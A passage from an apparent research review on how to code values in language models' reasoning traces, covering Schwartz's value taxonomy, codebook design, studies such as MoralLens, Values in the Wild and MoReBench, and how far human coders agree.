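The results fit this prediction. Neighbouring values accounted for 50.9 per cent of the models' wrong first choices, about twice the 24.4 per cent expected from the models' label preferences, while opposite values accounted for only 6.4 per cent. When a model wrongly chose a neighbour, the reference label was its second or third choice 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for other mistakes. But the models often label universalism as benevolence and almost never do the opposite.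 The circle can't explain this asymmetry, because a fuzzy boundary should produce errors in both directions, as it did for stimulation and hedonism.

Some of the same values are also hard to separate in people's survey answers. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, in *Bringing values back in*, examined a 21-question version of Schwartz's survey in 20 countries. Studies led by Davidov concluded that only hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and security could be treated as separate values, and merged the other six into pairs: power with achievement, tradition with conformity, and benevolence with universalism. The models also confused the values within each of the last two pairs. The comparison is loose, because people who rate two values similarly may still recognise the difference between them in a text. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values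 Scale?*, questioned whether merging was meaningful and proposed an alternative.

Merging categories makes coding more reliable. When Chetvergov and colleagues grouped the ten values into four broad ones, the models' accuracy rose from 68.3 to 82.0 per cent. Part of that increase comes from having fewer labels. After correction for chance, agreement with the reference labels rose from about 0.65 to 0.76. The improvement is limited because 55.5 per cent of the mistakes confused values from different broad groups. Even neighbouring values can fall in different groups, as security (conservation) and power (self-enhancement) do.

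Merged categories can hide the distinction a study needs. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for societal security strongly predicted negative views of immigration, while concern for personal security did not predict them. A single security score would have hidden this difference. Merging benevolence with universalism would be a particular problem for language models, since a model may have to choose between helping the user and protecting everybody else. Finer lists keep such distinctions, but people can disagree about how to apply them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, used all 19 values to code social media posts and found little agreement between people.

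A researcher can instead keep the categories separate and treat confusion between neighbours as a smaller disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha allows this if the researcher sets the difference between two labels to the number of steps between them on the circle. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) applies a similar idea to automatic classification, using the circle to relate the 19 values to one another. Distance on the circle is a poor guide to how much a mistake matters, though. Security and power are one step apart, but anyone assessing a model would want to know whether it was trying to protect people or control them.

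### Does a taxonomy of human values fit models?

Schwartz's circle describes how ratings vary from person to person, and models may not vary in the same way. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes research in which three models, given personality questionnaires, tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Their answers did not group into the five traits found in people, even where they scored well on a standard check of internal consistency.

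To test Schwartz's values, Ye and colleagues gave each of 33 models 21 prompts that steered it towards particular values, then scored the values in the resulting text. They measured how well different groupings explained which values rose and fell together, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Schwartz's ten values scored 0.23 and the four broad groups 0.56. In Schwartz's own 2012 data from people, the ten values scored 0.86 to 0.89.

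Ye and colleagues proposed five factors instead: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. These reached only 0.68, and on another measure of fit they did slightly worse than Schwartz's values. They also had an advantage, because the researchers had derived them from half of the same data, whereas a language model had matched each extracted value to the Schwartz category with the closest meaning. The study therefore shows that Schwartz's groups describe this data badly, but not that the five factors are a good replacement. Risk-taking opposed rule-following in the models' text, much as Schwartz's openness to change opposes conservation in people.

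Zheng and colleagues had 35 people and 12 models put the 140 moral statements in order of priority. They then compared which statements lay close together for people and for each model. The correlation between people and any model never exceeded 0.18. Consistency did not predict similarity to people. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave almost the same order every time but barely matched people, while GPT-5.1 was much less consistent and matched them better.

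This is weaker evidence against Schwartz than it seems. The human pattern came from differences between 35 people, while each model's pattern came from differences between ten runs of that model, which may be little more than noise. Two Qwen models gave the same order in every run, so there was no variation to analyse. The human pattern was also a set of three viewpoints found among those 35 people, rather than Schwartz's circle.

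The lack of variation among models is a wider problem. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models and 47 people completed a questionnaire on the ten values. The two groups' average scores ranked the values in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91, but individual people varied widely while the models formed two tight clusters. Average scores can show which values models rate highly, but researchers need respondents who differ to find out whether two values rise and fall together.

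*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports that models prompted to hold particular values answer questionnaires in line with human data. It makes no claim about the models' internal states, and the models may only be predicting how a person with those values would answer.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the directions inside models linked to values they express unprompted with those linked to values they express on request. The shared components formed groups consistent with Schwartz's circle, but the differing components did not. This is the best evidence against the claim that the structure is foreign to models, but the grouping may only reflect the meanings of words. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) shows that numerical representations of the survey questions' wording alone recover Schwartz's dimensions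 about as well as human answers do. A model could learn from text that tradition and novelty are opposites without having any motive to pursue either.

Values don't always form a circle in human data either. Strack and Dobewall found a structure closer to an ellipse in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*.

Whether Schwartz's structure of values holds for models matters more for some uses of the labels than for others. A coder can reliably mark appeals to security in a trace whether or not security and self-direction are opposites for the model that wrote it. Researchers assume the structure when they combine labels into Schwartz's four broad groups, or infer that a model which talks a lot about benevolence cares little about achievement. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) relies on such an assumption when it compares models and World Values Survey respondents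 on the same ten values. Models voted on which of these values each survey question reflects, so the categories were set before the comparison rather than derived from it.

### Comparing labels with other measures

In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model inferred participants' Schwartz values from their casual conversations with a chatbot, and the results correlated at about 0.58 with the participants' questionnaire answers. When participants saw both profiles without knowing which was which, 75 per cent thought the questionnaire profile represented them better. The model did worst on values that had never come up in conversation, and this limitation applies to reasoning traces too.

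There is little comparable evidence for models. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.874 between a judge's scores and models' own questionnaire ratings, but the same models' value priorities shifted when they faced concrete conflicts. Universalism fell in eight of the ten models and benevolence rose in all ten. Since judges tend to mistake universalism for benevolence, a researcher who saw this shift in coded text would have to rule out mislabelling before concluding that the models' priorities had changed.

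## Codebooks and open-ended extraction

Coders who share a list of values can still disagree about when a label applies. Suppose a reasoning trace includes the sentence "The user wants an honest opinion, but a blunt one could hurt her." One coder might label this honesty. Another might object that the user, not the model, wants honesty, and a third might wait to see which consideration the model acts on. All three know what honesty is, but they lack shared rules for applying the label, which a codebook supplies.

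Researchers can write the rules for a fixed list of values before coding begins, let a model name values in its own words and group the names later, or have experts write a separate checklist for every prompt. The same questions come up with all three methods, and if the researcher leaves one unanswered, coders will each decide it for themselves.

### What a codebook has to settle

Coders need to know how much text to label at a time. A single sentence is often too short to interpret. "That would be wrong", for example, expresses a value only in light of what comes before it. Labelling the whole trace provides plenty of context but hides changes of mind. Labelling each step is a compromise, but someone has to decide where each step ends. *STOP* (2026), a study of how to shorten models' reasoning, used an automatic rule to divide traces into segments and a model to label what each segment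 did, such as exploring an idea or reaching an intermediate conclusion. The model's labels matched human ones for 88.9 per cent of 463 segments. Most of the mismatches came from how the rule divided the text. Some segments did two things at once, for example, so either label was reasonable. Steps that weigh one value against another will cause the same problem unless coders can give a segment several labels.

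Coders who mark their own passages can also disagree about where a passage starts and ends. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models applied one codebook to records of AI agents at work. In ten records, all three marked the same 523 passages and gave 330 of them (63 per cent) identical labels at two levels of detail. This figure leaves out passages that only some of the models marked, so it probably overstates how similar their coding was. Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the text into passages before coding begins, while still letting coders read the whole trace.

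A codebook also has to distinguish mentioning a value from endorsing it, which coders can do by answering a separate question about each. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), a study of attempts to steer AI agents' decisions, took this approach with concepts other than values. Three model judges read 1,600 reasoning traces and recorded whether each trace mentioned a concept, whether the model believed it, and whether the model used it to justify its decision. In 94.5 per cent of traces, all three judges agreed on whether the concept was mentioned. Where they agreed that it was, they gave the same answer about belief in 87.9 per cent of traces and about justification in 83.9 per cent. On traces from GPT-5.4 mini, however, the judges agreed about belief only 10.2 per cent of the time.

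People have coded stance towards values more consistently. For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, two people independently coded 240 texts by GPT-4o for whether each value was present and, if so, whether the text encouraged it, discouraged it or stayed neutral. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 both for presence alone and with stance included, so adding stance hardly affected agreement. But all the texts came from one model, and reasoning traces that argue for and against the same position are likely to be harder to code.

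Researchers also have to decide whether a value must be stated to count. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues used one prompt to extract every value an assistant expressed, including implied ones, and another to extract only explicitly stated values. In one published example, an assistant shortened some product titles. The first prompt produced helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, while the second produced "none". Both results are defensible, but studies using only one or the other prompt would report very different values.

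The treatment of implied values may also explain a gap between two results in the same study. When a model listed only the values that users explicitly expressed, it found at least one in 45.1 per cent of conversations. When it classified how Claude responded to users' values, including values that users "strongly imply", it found values to respond to in 64.3 per cent of the same conversations. The two prompts differ in other ways too, so implied values may not account for the whole gap. For reasoning traces, a broad rule about implied values could make some labels useless. Helpfulness, for example, would apply to nearly every trace, because almost any attempt to answer a question implies it.

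Traces also contain values that belong to others, such as the user, the developer whose policy the model recalls, or the characters in a dilemma. Huang and colleagues' reviewers ran into this problem when Claude wrote a prayer for a user, because the extracted values could include religious devotion. The extraction prompt encouraged such labels by telling the model to look for places where Claude endorsed the user's values and helped the user achieve them. This may have inflated the study's finding that Claude often mirrors users' values. When the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one 20.1 per cent of the time in supportive conversations and 1.2 per cent of the time in those where it strongly resisted the user. Coders can distinguish the model's values from other people's by recording whose value it is in a separate field.

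Reasoning traces include many ideas that the model considers and then drops, more than finished answers do. In one trace published by Samway and colleagues, a self-driving car must spare either an elderly woman or an elderly man. The trace lists future contributions and dependents as possible factors, acknowledges that there is no information about either, and includes random choice as an option. The model then picks the woman because "historically, there may be a societal inclination to prioritize women". The judge labelled the trace with future contributions and dependents, which the model couldn't apply without that information. It left out both random choice and the custom of putting women first, which was the model's stated reason. The taxonomy has no category for that custom, although the judge could have chosen "Other".

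Coders could record whether the model relied on a consideration, found it outweighed, or dropped it as irrelevant. A model that breaks a promise to save a life may still treat the promise as a reason, so coders shouldn't count an outweighed value as a rejected one.

### A sample entry

An entry for honesty, for coders who label each step of a trace, might read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
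| Definition | The model treats telling the truth, or avoiding a false impression, as a reason for or against something it might do. |
| Include | Any step that gives truthfulness as a reason, even if the word "honest" doesn't appear or another reason outweighs it. Example: "I should tell the user the truth, even if it upsets them." |
| Exclude | Steps that only report someone else's wish for honesty, check a fact or calculation, or use "honestly" for emphasis. Also exclude steps where the model raises honesty and decides that it is irrelevant. |
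| Borderline case | "She asked for a frank review, so I'll point out the plot holes." Don't apply the label, because the model's reason is her request. Apply it if the model adds that praise alone would mislead her. |

Under these rules, the sentence about the user who wants an honest opinion doesn't count as honesty, although it might count as care. Another researcher could reasonably set different rules, and some would count checking a fact as honesty. The entry excludes it because reasoning models check their work constantly, and coders would otherwise find honesty in traces about arithmetic.

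### Pilot coding and revision

Nobody can foresee every borderline case, so researchers try out a draft codebook before relying on it. Two or more coders independently label the same small batch of traces and then go through their disagreements. The researchers revise the codebook if a definition was unclear or a category was missing, but can leave it alone if a coder made a mistake. Some sentences support two readings, and requiring coders to pick a particular one will raise agreement without making the label more accurate.

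Revising a coding scheme can improve agreement between annotators much more for some traces than for others. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators classified the style of reasoning as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined in 34 traces from a reasoning model and 34 from an ordinary model built on the same base. Cohen's kappa was only 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the ordinary one. After the researchers revised the scheme and the annotators relabelled the traces, kappa rose to 0.48 and 0.19. The paper attributes the difference between the models to clearer signals in the reasoning model's traces. If so, better definitions alone would not have made the ordinary model's traces easy to code.

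Agreement on relabelled traces also overstates the codebook's reliability, because the coders have seen the texts before and the researchers wrote the new rules with those texts in mind. A fair test needs traces that nobody used while drafting the codebook. These should come from all the models and kinds of prompt that the study will compare, since rules that work for short traces about car crashes may fail on long ones about medical advice. If the results lead to another revision, testing it requires a fresh set of traces. A model judge also needs to be tested on unused traces, because researchers can easily tune its prompt to the examples they have.

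### MoralLens: a fixed list

Samway and colleagues built their MoralLens taxonomy by reading about 100 responses to their self-driving-car dilemmas and identifying 16 common rationales. They assigned eight to consequentialism (judging acts by their results) and eight to deontology (judging acts by duties and rules). The full dataset has 425,600 responses from 85 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the judge, assigned an average of 1.72 rationales per response.

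Each rationale has a one-sentence definition, with no exclusion rules or borderline cases. The definitions describe ways of choosing, such as "Prioritize the one who has more people depending on them", which suggests that a label applies only if the model acted on the rationale or at least endorsed it. But the judge only had to find rationales that were present. This probably explains the labels for the trace about the elderly couple, where the model mentioned dependents but didn't prioritise anyone because of them.

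Sorting the rationales into two theories adds another source of error. MoralLens treats saving the vulnerable as deontological. In the trace about homeless people and executives, however, the model favoured the homeless people because they might lack the resources to recover, which is a claim about consequences. The judge's label was reasonable, but MoralLens counts it towards the wrong theory. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some rationales could fit either theory, depending on how a model uses them.

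The researchers summarise the labels by subtracting the deontological share from the consequentialist share, which gives a score between −1 and 1. If a model writes, "All lives are equally valuable, so the car should save the larger group," the judge might reasonably return two labels, saving the most lives (consequentialist) and egalitarianism (deontological). The score for this response depends on the order of the labels and on how the researchers weight them.

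| Weighting | Weights | Score with most lives first | Score with egalitarianism first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverse rank | 1 and 1/2 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| First label only | 1 and 0 | 1 | −1 |

Samway and colleagues weighted each consideration by its inverse rank, so the first score is (1 − 1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 0.33. Swapping the labels turns a mildly consequentialist response into a mildly deontological one, although little in the text supports ranking either consideration above the other.

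Such swaps could affect the study's main comparison. The average score was 0.05 when models reasoned before deciding and 0.23 when they explained a decision afterwards. If every response had one label of each kind, reversing the order in 27 per cent of them would produce a difference that large. There is no sign that this happened, and random reversals would largely cancel out. But the researchers checked the judge's choice of labels, not their order.

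For that check, two graduate students in machine learning labelled a sample of responses. On average, about 85 per cent of the judge's labels matched a student's (its precision), and the judge found about 86 per cent of the students' labels (its recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.82. These are good results for a list of 16 rationales, but they depend almost entirely on one student, who labelled 64 responses while the other labelled eight.

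The two students' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.808 on those eight responses. At the study's average rate, eight responses would have about 14 labels, so most of the 16 rationales would have come up once or not at all. This is too little evidence to tell whether people can apply the list consistently.

The sample also came from only two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both ordinary models that reasoned before deciding. Yet the study draws conclusions about two other kinds of text. It reports that explanations written after a decision are more consequentialist than reasoning written before it, and that five of six reasoning models are more consequentialist than their ordinary counterparts. Both conclusions assume that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every kind of text. That is doubtful for reasoning models, whose traces may contain many more ideas that the model raises and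 then drops. A judge that labels ideas merely because they are mentioned would count these, so the difference between the models could partly reflect how much they write. Coding a few dozen traces of each kind by hand would have tested this assumption.

### *Values in the Wild*: open-ended extraction

Huang and colleagues started without a list of values. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read conversations and identify values that Claude promoted through its choices and framing or implied by redirecting a request, as well as any of the user's values that Claude endorsed. The model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, then named each value in one to four words or answered "none". It coded Claude's visible messages, not hidden reasoning. To protect privacy, the researchers didn't read the conversations, and they removed any value that appeared in only one or a few of them.

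This left 3,307 distinct values, which the researchers organised into a hierarchy. A program grouped values with similar meanings, and a language model named the groups and assigned each value to one. Repeating the process produced 266 groups, then 26, and finally five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. The researchers reviewed all the groups and rewrote unclear names. They had decided in advance to have five top-level groups, so that number does not reflect a pattern in the data.

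Open-ended extraction can find values that no one would have thought to list. For example, Claude often expressed "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice and "historical accuracy" when discussing controversial events. Because the 3,307 values are much more detailed than developers' model specifications, Anthropic later used them to write test scenarios.

The drawback is that one value can appear under many names. The list includes personal autonomy, patient autonomy, learner autonomy and team autonomy, so measuring how often Claude expressed autonomy requires deciding which of these to combine. Three-quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than about 125 of the 308,210 conversations (0.04 per cent). How common these rare values look depends largely on how they are grouped.

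### Checking labels and coding independently

Six reviewers tested the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They approved the model's list of Claude's values in 79 of them (98.8 per cent). These conversations may differ from ordinary ones, and 80 is a small sample for checking a list of 3,307 values. The bigger problem is that the reviewers saw the model's list before judging it. Huang and colleagues told them to think of the values they would have named themselves, then check that the list covered these and didn't infer too much or too little.

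A reviewer can approve a list of values that they would probably not have written themselves. In another of the published examples, a user wants proof that currency trading is forbidden under Islamic law, and the assistant describes the scholars' differing views and recommends consulting one of them. Claude listed the values as epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise, which most reviewers would surely accept. They might just as readily have accepted honesty, caution and balance, a list that shares no labels with Claude's. An approval rate of 98.8 per cent therefore shows that the lists were plausible, but not that another coder would have produced the same ones. Huang and colleagues did not test agreement between reviewers, and they name this as a limitation.

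Independent coding is a stricter test because the coder can't rely on the model's answer. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) describes such a test on reasoning traces, though for programming tasks rather than values. Two models labelled the traces using a list of eight reasoning actions, such as understanding the task or verifying a solution. Two people then coded a random sample independently, and their labels agreed with the models' at a kappa of 0.816. This is stronger evidence than the 98.8 per cent figure, even though the number is lower. Results also depend on how strictly researchers count a match. The reference labels of Chetvergov and colleagues look much better if one supporting coder is enough than if both must agree.

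Open-ended labels make independent coding difficult because coders will use different words for the same value. Someone then has to decide whether "candour" matches "honesty" before calculating agreement. Researchers can avoid this by extracting values openly first and then turning the results into a fixed list. Coders can then answer the same yes-or-no questions and be compared value by value. Anthropic made such a list in its July 2026 follow-up. Researchers manually condensed the 3,307 values to 339, and Claude then marked each one as present or absent in 309,815 conversations.

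With such a long list, even a low error rate can produce many false labels. If a judge wrongly answered "present" to only 1 per cent of the 339 questions, it would add about three false values to every conversation, almost as many as the four values per conversation that open-ended extraction had found. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Anthropic checked the labels by manual review and by testing 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels.

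### Scoring against expert rubrics

Experts can also write down what good reasoning about a particular prompt should contain, and a coder can then check each trace against this rubric. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system has to act on its own. A criterion might require the reasoning to list everyone the decision affects. The experts weighted each criterion from −3, for something that would badly damage the reasoning, to 3, for something critically important. A trace scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones.

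A rubric can be more precise than a general codebook because a criterion can require the model to explain how a consideration affects the decision, not just mention it. But the score measures how good the reasoning is in the experts' view, not which values it expresses. To find out how often a model appeals to honesty, a researcher would also have to label the criteria with values.

Chiu and colleagues' main results are for reasoning traces, although for closed models such as GPT-5 these are usually summaries of the trace rather than the original text. The models did well at avoiding harmful recommendations, satisfying 81.1 per cent of those criteria on average. They satisfied only 47.9 per cent of the criteria for logical reasoning, which covers how a model weighs one moral consideration against another. (These averages come from the paper's table of results; its text gives lower figures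 of 77.5 and 41.5 per cent.)

Longer traces have more chances to meet a criterion, which may be why the largest model didn't score highest in any of the five model families. When Chiu and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five. Whether larger models reason better about morality therefore depends on whether one values thoroughness or conciseness. Coders who count values face the same choice, because longer traces usually mention more values.

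To test the grading, two experts independently decided whether responses from three models met each criterion in 100 dilemmas, 7,176 decisions in all. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.75. GPT-oss-120b, the judge that Chiu and colleagues chose, had an F1 score of 0.76 against the experts in its worst category. This check was much larger than the one for MoralLens, but Chiu and colleagues describe the graded texts as responses, so the figures may not hold for the reasoning traces behind their main results.

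The researchers also tested whether the rubrics favour a particular conclusion. Two groups of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite choices in the same 30 dilemmas. Their reasoning scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. This suggests that a rubric can assess reasoning without rewarding a particular answer, though 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias.

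In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that MoReBench's criteria are too narrow. The benchmark's instructions required each criterion to describe something that most good responses would include, whatever line of argument they took. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against this rule and propose changes, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed. The models rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria. When GPT-oss-120b rescored 13 models' open-ended responses against the revised criteria, their average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The responses and the judge were unchanged, so the whole increase came from the new wording of the criteria.

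It is less clear that the new scores are more accurate. A more general criterion is almost always easier to meet, so scores would have risen even if the original criteria had been fair. Zhu and Lazar offer better evidence by comparing 5,181 pairs of human-written and model-written criteria that made the same or a similar moral point. Responses met the human version in 81.4 per cent of cases and the model version in 89.4 per cent. The human versions often bundled several demands, such as requiring a solution to be "suitable and humane", although the instructions called for one point per criterion. Such bundling is a real fault and makes a low score hard to interpret.

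Rubrics also miss considerations that their writers didn't think of. In 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 cases in which a model-written rubric contained a point missing from the human one, and 2,542 cases of the reverse. Many of the extra points in the model-written rubrics were about presenting a balanced view or suggesting practical steps, which arguably aren't moral considerations. But those rubrics also included deception or manipulation 185 times when the human rubric didn't, compared with 23 times the other way round. A trace that discussed deception in one of those 185 cases might have been given no credit for it under the human rubric.

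The rewritten criteria may also be too lenient to distinguish good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 under the new wording, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar take such results as a sign that even small models can recognise and weigh moral considerations. The criteria may instead be so general that any response that mentions the right topics scores well. Experts could test this by writing deliberately weak responses and checking whether those also score close to 90.

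## How far human coders agree about values in text

People who code the same text for values often disagree, even with training and written definitions. Most of the evidence comes from arguments, tweets and other social media posts written by people, so it is only an indirect guide to how well coders would agree on AI reasoning traces. It is still relevant to those traces because researchers usually check model judges against human labels, which are a weak standard when people can't agree on them.

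### Tweets and arguments

Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, had 13 trained undergraduates code 35,108 tweets on seven topics. At least three students read each tweet and marked which of ten categories it expressed, a virtue and a vice for each of the five moral foundations (care and harm, for example). Agreement across all the categories, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.16 for tweets about All Lives Matter to 0.38 for tweets about Black Lives Matter. Agreement varied more for single categories. For loyalty, kappa was 0.64 in the Black Lives Matter tweets but 0.11 in tweets collected for research on hate speech.

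Hoover and colleagues argue that agreement was "reasonably high" after adjusting for how rare the categories were. Their adjusted measure, PABAK, is twice the proportion of agreement, minus 1. For purity in the hate-speech collection it was 0.98, so the student coders agreed 99 per cent of the time. But only six of the 4,961 tweets received the purity label, and kappa was 0.10. The coders agreed that purity was almost always absent, but there is little sign that they could agree on which tweets expressed it.

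Coders agreed more about the values in arguments. In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to code 5,270 short arguments for 54 values, most of them from Schwartz's surveys. Three people read each argument, imagined asking its author "Why is that good?" and decided whether each value might be the answer. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.49 across the values. The coders took an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds per argument, or about three seconds per value, so they can't have thought hard about most of the values. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling so many values at once.

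People appear to agree much more when they only have to approve a list of values, but this may be because they approve nearly everything. For *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three people judged whether machine-written values, rights and duties were relevant to a situation. Pairs of them agreed 90 per cent of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.07. If each judgement was a plain yes or no, these figures imply that they called about 94 per cent of the items relevant. With so few rejections, the results provide little evidence about whether they would agree on which items to reject.

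### A thousand readers of social media posts

Epstein and colleagues used far more coders. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and had 1,079 people rate 5,211 of them. Each person rated 30 posts, which produced 32,370 annotations, and a typical post had six raters. The raters scored how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. Before starting, they practised on four invented posts and had to rate at least two of four test posts correctly.

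When two readers ranked the 19 values for the same post, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.201. The average was 0.260 between one reader's ranking and the average of the others', so readers agreed somewhat about what the posts expressed, but not much.

Epstein and colleagues point out that this measure understates agreement. If two readers each see a trace of one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly below zero even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If neither reader sees any values, they agree perfectly, but their correlation can't be calculated, so the pair is excluded. The questionnaire may also have lowered the measured agreement. Readers first rated broad groups of values and were shown the specific values in a group only if they thought the post expressed that group, so one early disagreement could create several later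 ones.

Agreement on individual values is harder to judge. The study reports the average gap between a reader's score and the mean score of the other readers. The table compares this gap with how strongly readers saw the value in posts that GPT-4o had not flagged for it in a preliminary screening.

| Value | Average gap between a reader and the others | Average score in unflagged posts |
|---|---|---|
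| Caring | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| Humility | 1.62 | 1.35 |
| Dependability | 1.51 | 1.24 |
| Universal concern | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Tradition | 1.17 | 0.68 |
| Stimulation | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Preservation of nature | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Dominance | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Personal security | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Epstein and colleagues describe humility, caring and dependability as the most subjective values, and personal security and dominance as among the most agreed upon. But the gap between individual readers' scores and the average shrinks almost in step with the average itself, so it may mostly reflect how rarely readers saw each value. Someone who scored every unflagged post 0 for personal security would have been only 0.21 from the average, closer than real readers usually were.

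Readers gave posts that the screening model had flagged for preservation of nature an average of 3.08, against 0.47 for the rest, so they clearly recognised that value. For humility the averages were 1.43 and 1.35, a difference that could easily be chance. Either the model couldn't find humility or readers had no shared idea of what it looks like in a post. The large gap between readers suggests that the second explanation is at least part of the reason.

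### What modelling each reader adds

If readers disagree in consistent ways, a program given information about a reader should predict that person's scores better. To test this, Epstein and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on the average scores for the 600 posts with the most agreement in a sample of 1,000. Its predictions correlated with individual readers' scores at 0.294. They then adjusted the predictions for each reader using that person's answers to 25 extra questions, chosen because people had disagreed about them in a pilot study. This raised the correlation to 0.334.

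The paper presents the result as a 66 per cent improvement on the agreement of 0.201 between two people, but most of that improvement came from the first step, which treats all readers alike. Predicting the average beats a randomly chosen person largely because an average is less erratic. Personalising the predictions added 0.04, or about 14 per cent. This may overstate what the 25 answers contributed, because the personalising step also learned from more posts (3,000 rather than 600).

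The gain was larger on the Twitter corpus. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) trained a language model to predict the label that each coder gave each tweet. With no information about the coder, the model made the same prediction for everyone, and its F1 score was 62.6 out of 100. Adding a fixed leaning for each coder towards or away from each label raised the score to 66.8, and learning a fuller pattern for each coder raised it to 72.8.

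About two-fifths of the improvement therefore came from the simplest possible difference between coders, that some apply a label more readily than others. Part of the rest may reflect which tweets people received. Some groups of coders had no tweets in common, so what looks like a personal view of loyalty could partly be a feature of the topic. (Ren and colleagues count 23 coders in the corpus, while Hoover and colleagues reported 13.)

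### The same verdict for different reasons

People can also agree about whether an act is wrong without agreeing about why. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave people and models 500 short items from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgement problems. Three people from a pool of five answered each item, as did seven models. The people and models judged the scenarios and chose the reasons for their own verdicts; they did not code any reasoning traces.

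The human coders agreed well on the verdicts, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.755, but less on the reasons. In two of the five domains, they could pick several principles from a list of ten based on Ross's duties, such as avoiding harm, truthfulness and keeping promises. For the other two rows of the table, they picked a single option.

| Reason given | Two people | Two frontier models | Two open models | A person and a model |
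|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs (Jaccard) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Principles, duties and excuses (Jaccard) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong or right with the excuse (agreement) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Why a treatment is deserved or fair (agreement) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The figures of 0.755, 0.42 and 0.27 are not directly comparable, because kappa and Jaccard overlap are different scales. Two people who each choose two principles and share one of them score only 0.33 on Jaccard. Percentage agreement is a fairer comparison, and it was 88 per cent for verdicts, against 63 and 73 per cent for the single-choice reasons. Some of that difference arises because people choosing among four or more reasons have more ways to disagree than people choosing between two verdicts.

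Coders can choose different labels even when nobody has misunderstood the text. In one item, someone is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people rejected the excuse, and two classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay. All the models also rejected it, but classed it as morally wrong. Both descriptions are true, but the form allowed each coder to choose only one.

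The three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) agreed with one another about reasons more than people did. A researcher who replaced three people with these models would therefore report higher reliability but get different labels. For duties and excuses, the models most often chose "morally wrong" (57 per cent), while people most often chose "irrelevant" (38 per cent). The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did.

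Machidon and colleagues conclude that models and people differ systematically in their moral grounds. The shift towards "morally wrong" supports this, but the overlap figures for the principles are weaker evidence. Two people overlapped by 0.42 and 0.27, and a person and a model by 0.35 and 0.24, so on this measure the models were nearly as close to the annotators as the annotators were to each other. The five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, and a more varied group might have agreed even less.

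These results probably understate how well people could code the same principles in a trace. Somebody who thinks promises matter little can still recognise that a model has given a promise as its reason. But people don't entirely separate recognising a value from endorsing it. In the study of social media posts, how strongly readers held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. This was true for eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read.

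### Why coders disagree

Low agreement has several possible causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

Some coders are careless. In an initial trial, Kiesel and colleagues rejected 154 pieces of work, about 5 per cent of the total, because crowdworkers had ignored the instructions. They then kept 27 people for most of the coding. Epstein and colleagues removed people who failed either of two attention checks, and agreement among the rest was still low. But those checks were easy (one asked people to type a number shown in a picture) and would not catch someone who got tired by the twentieth post. A better test is to give coders a few texts twice without telling them, because a coder who contradicts their own earlier labels can't be expected to match anyone else's.

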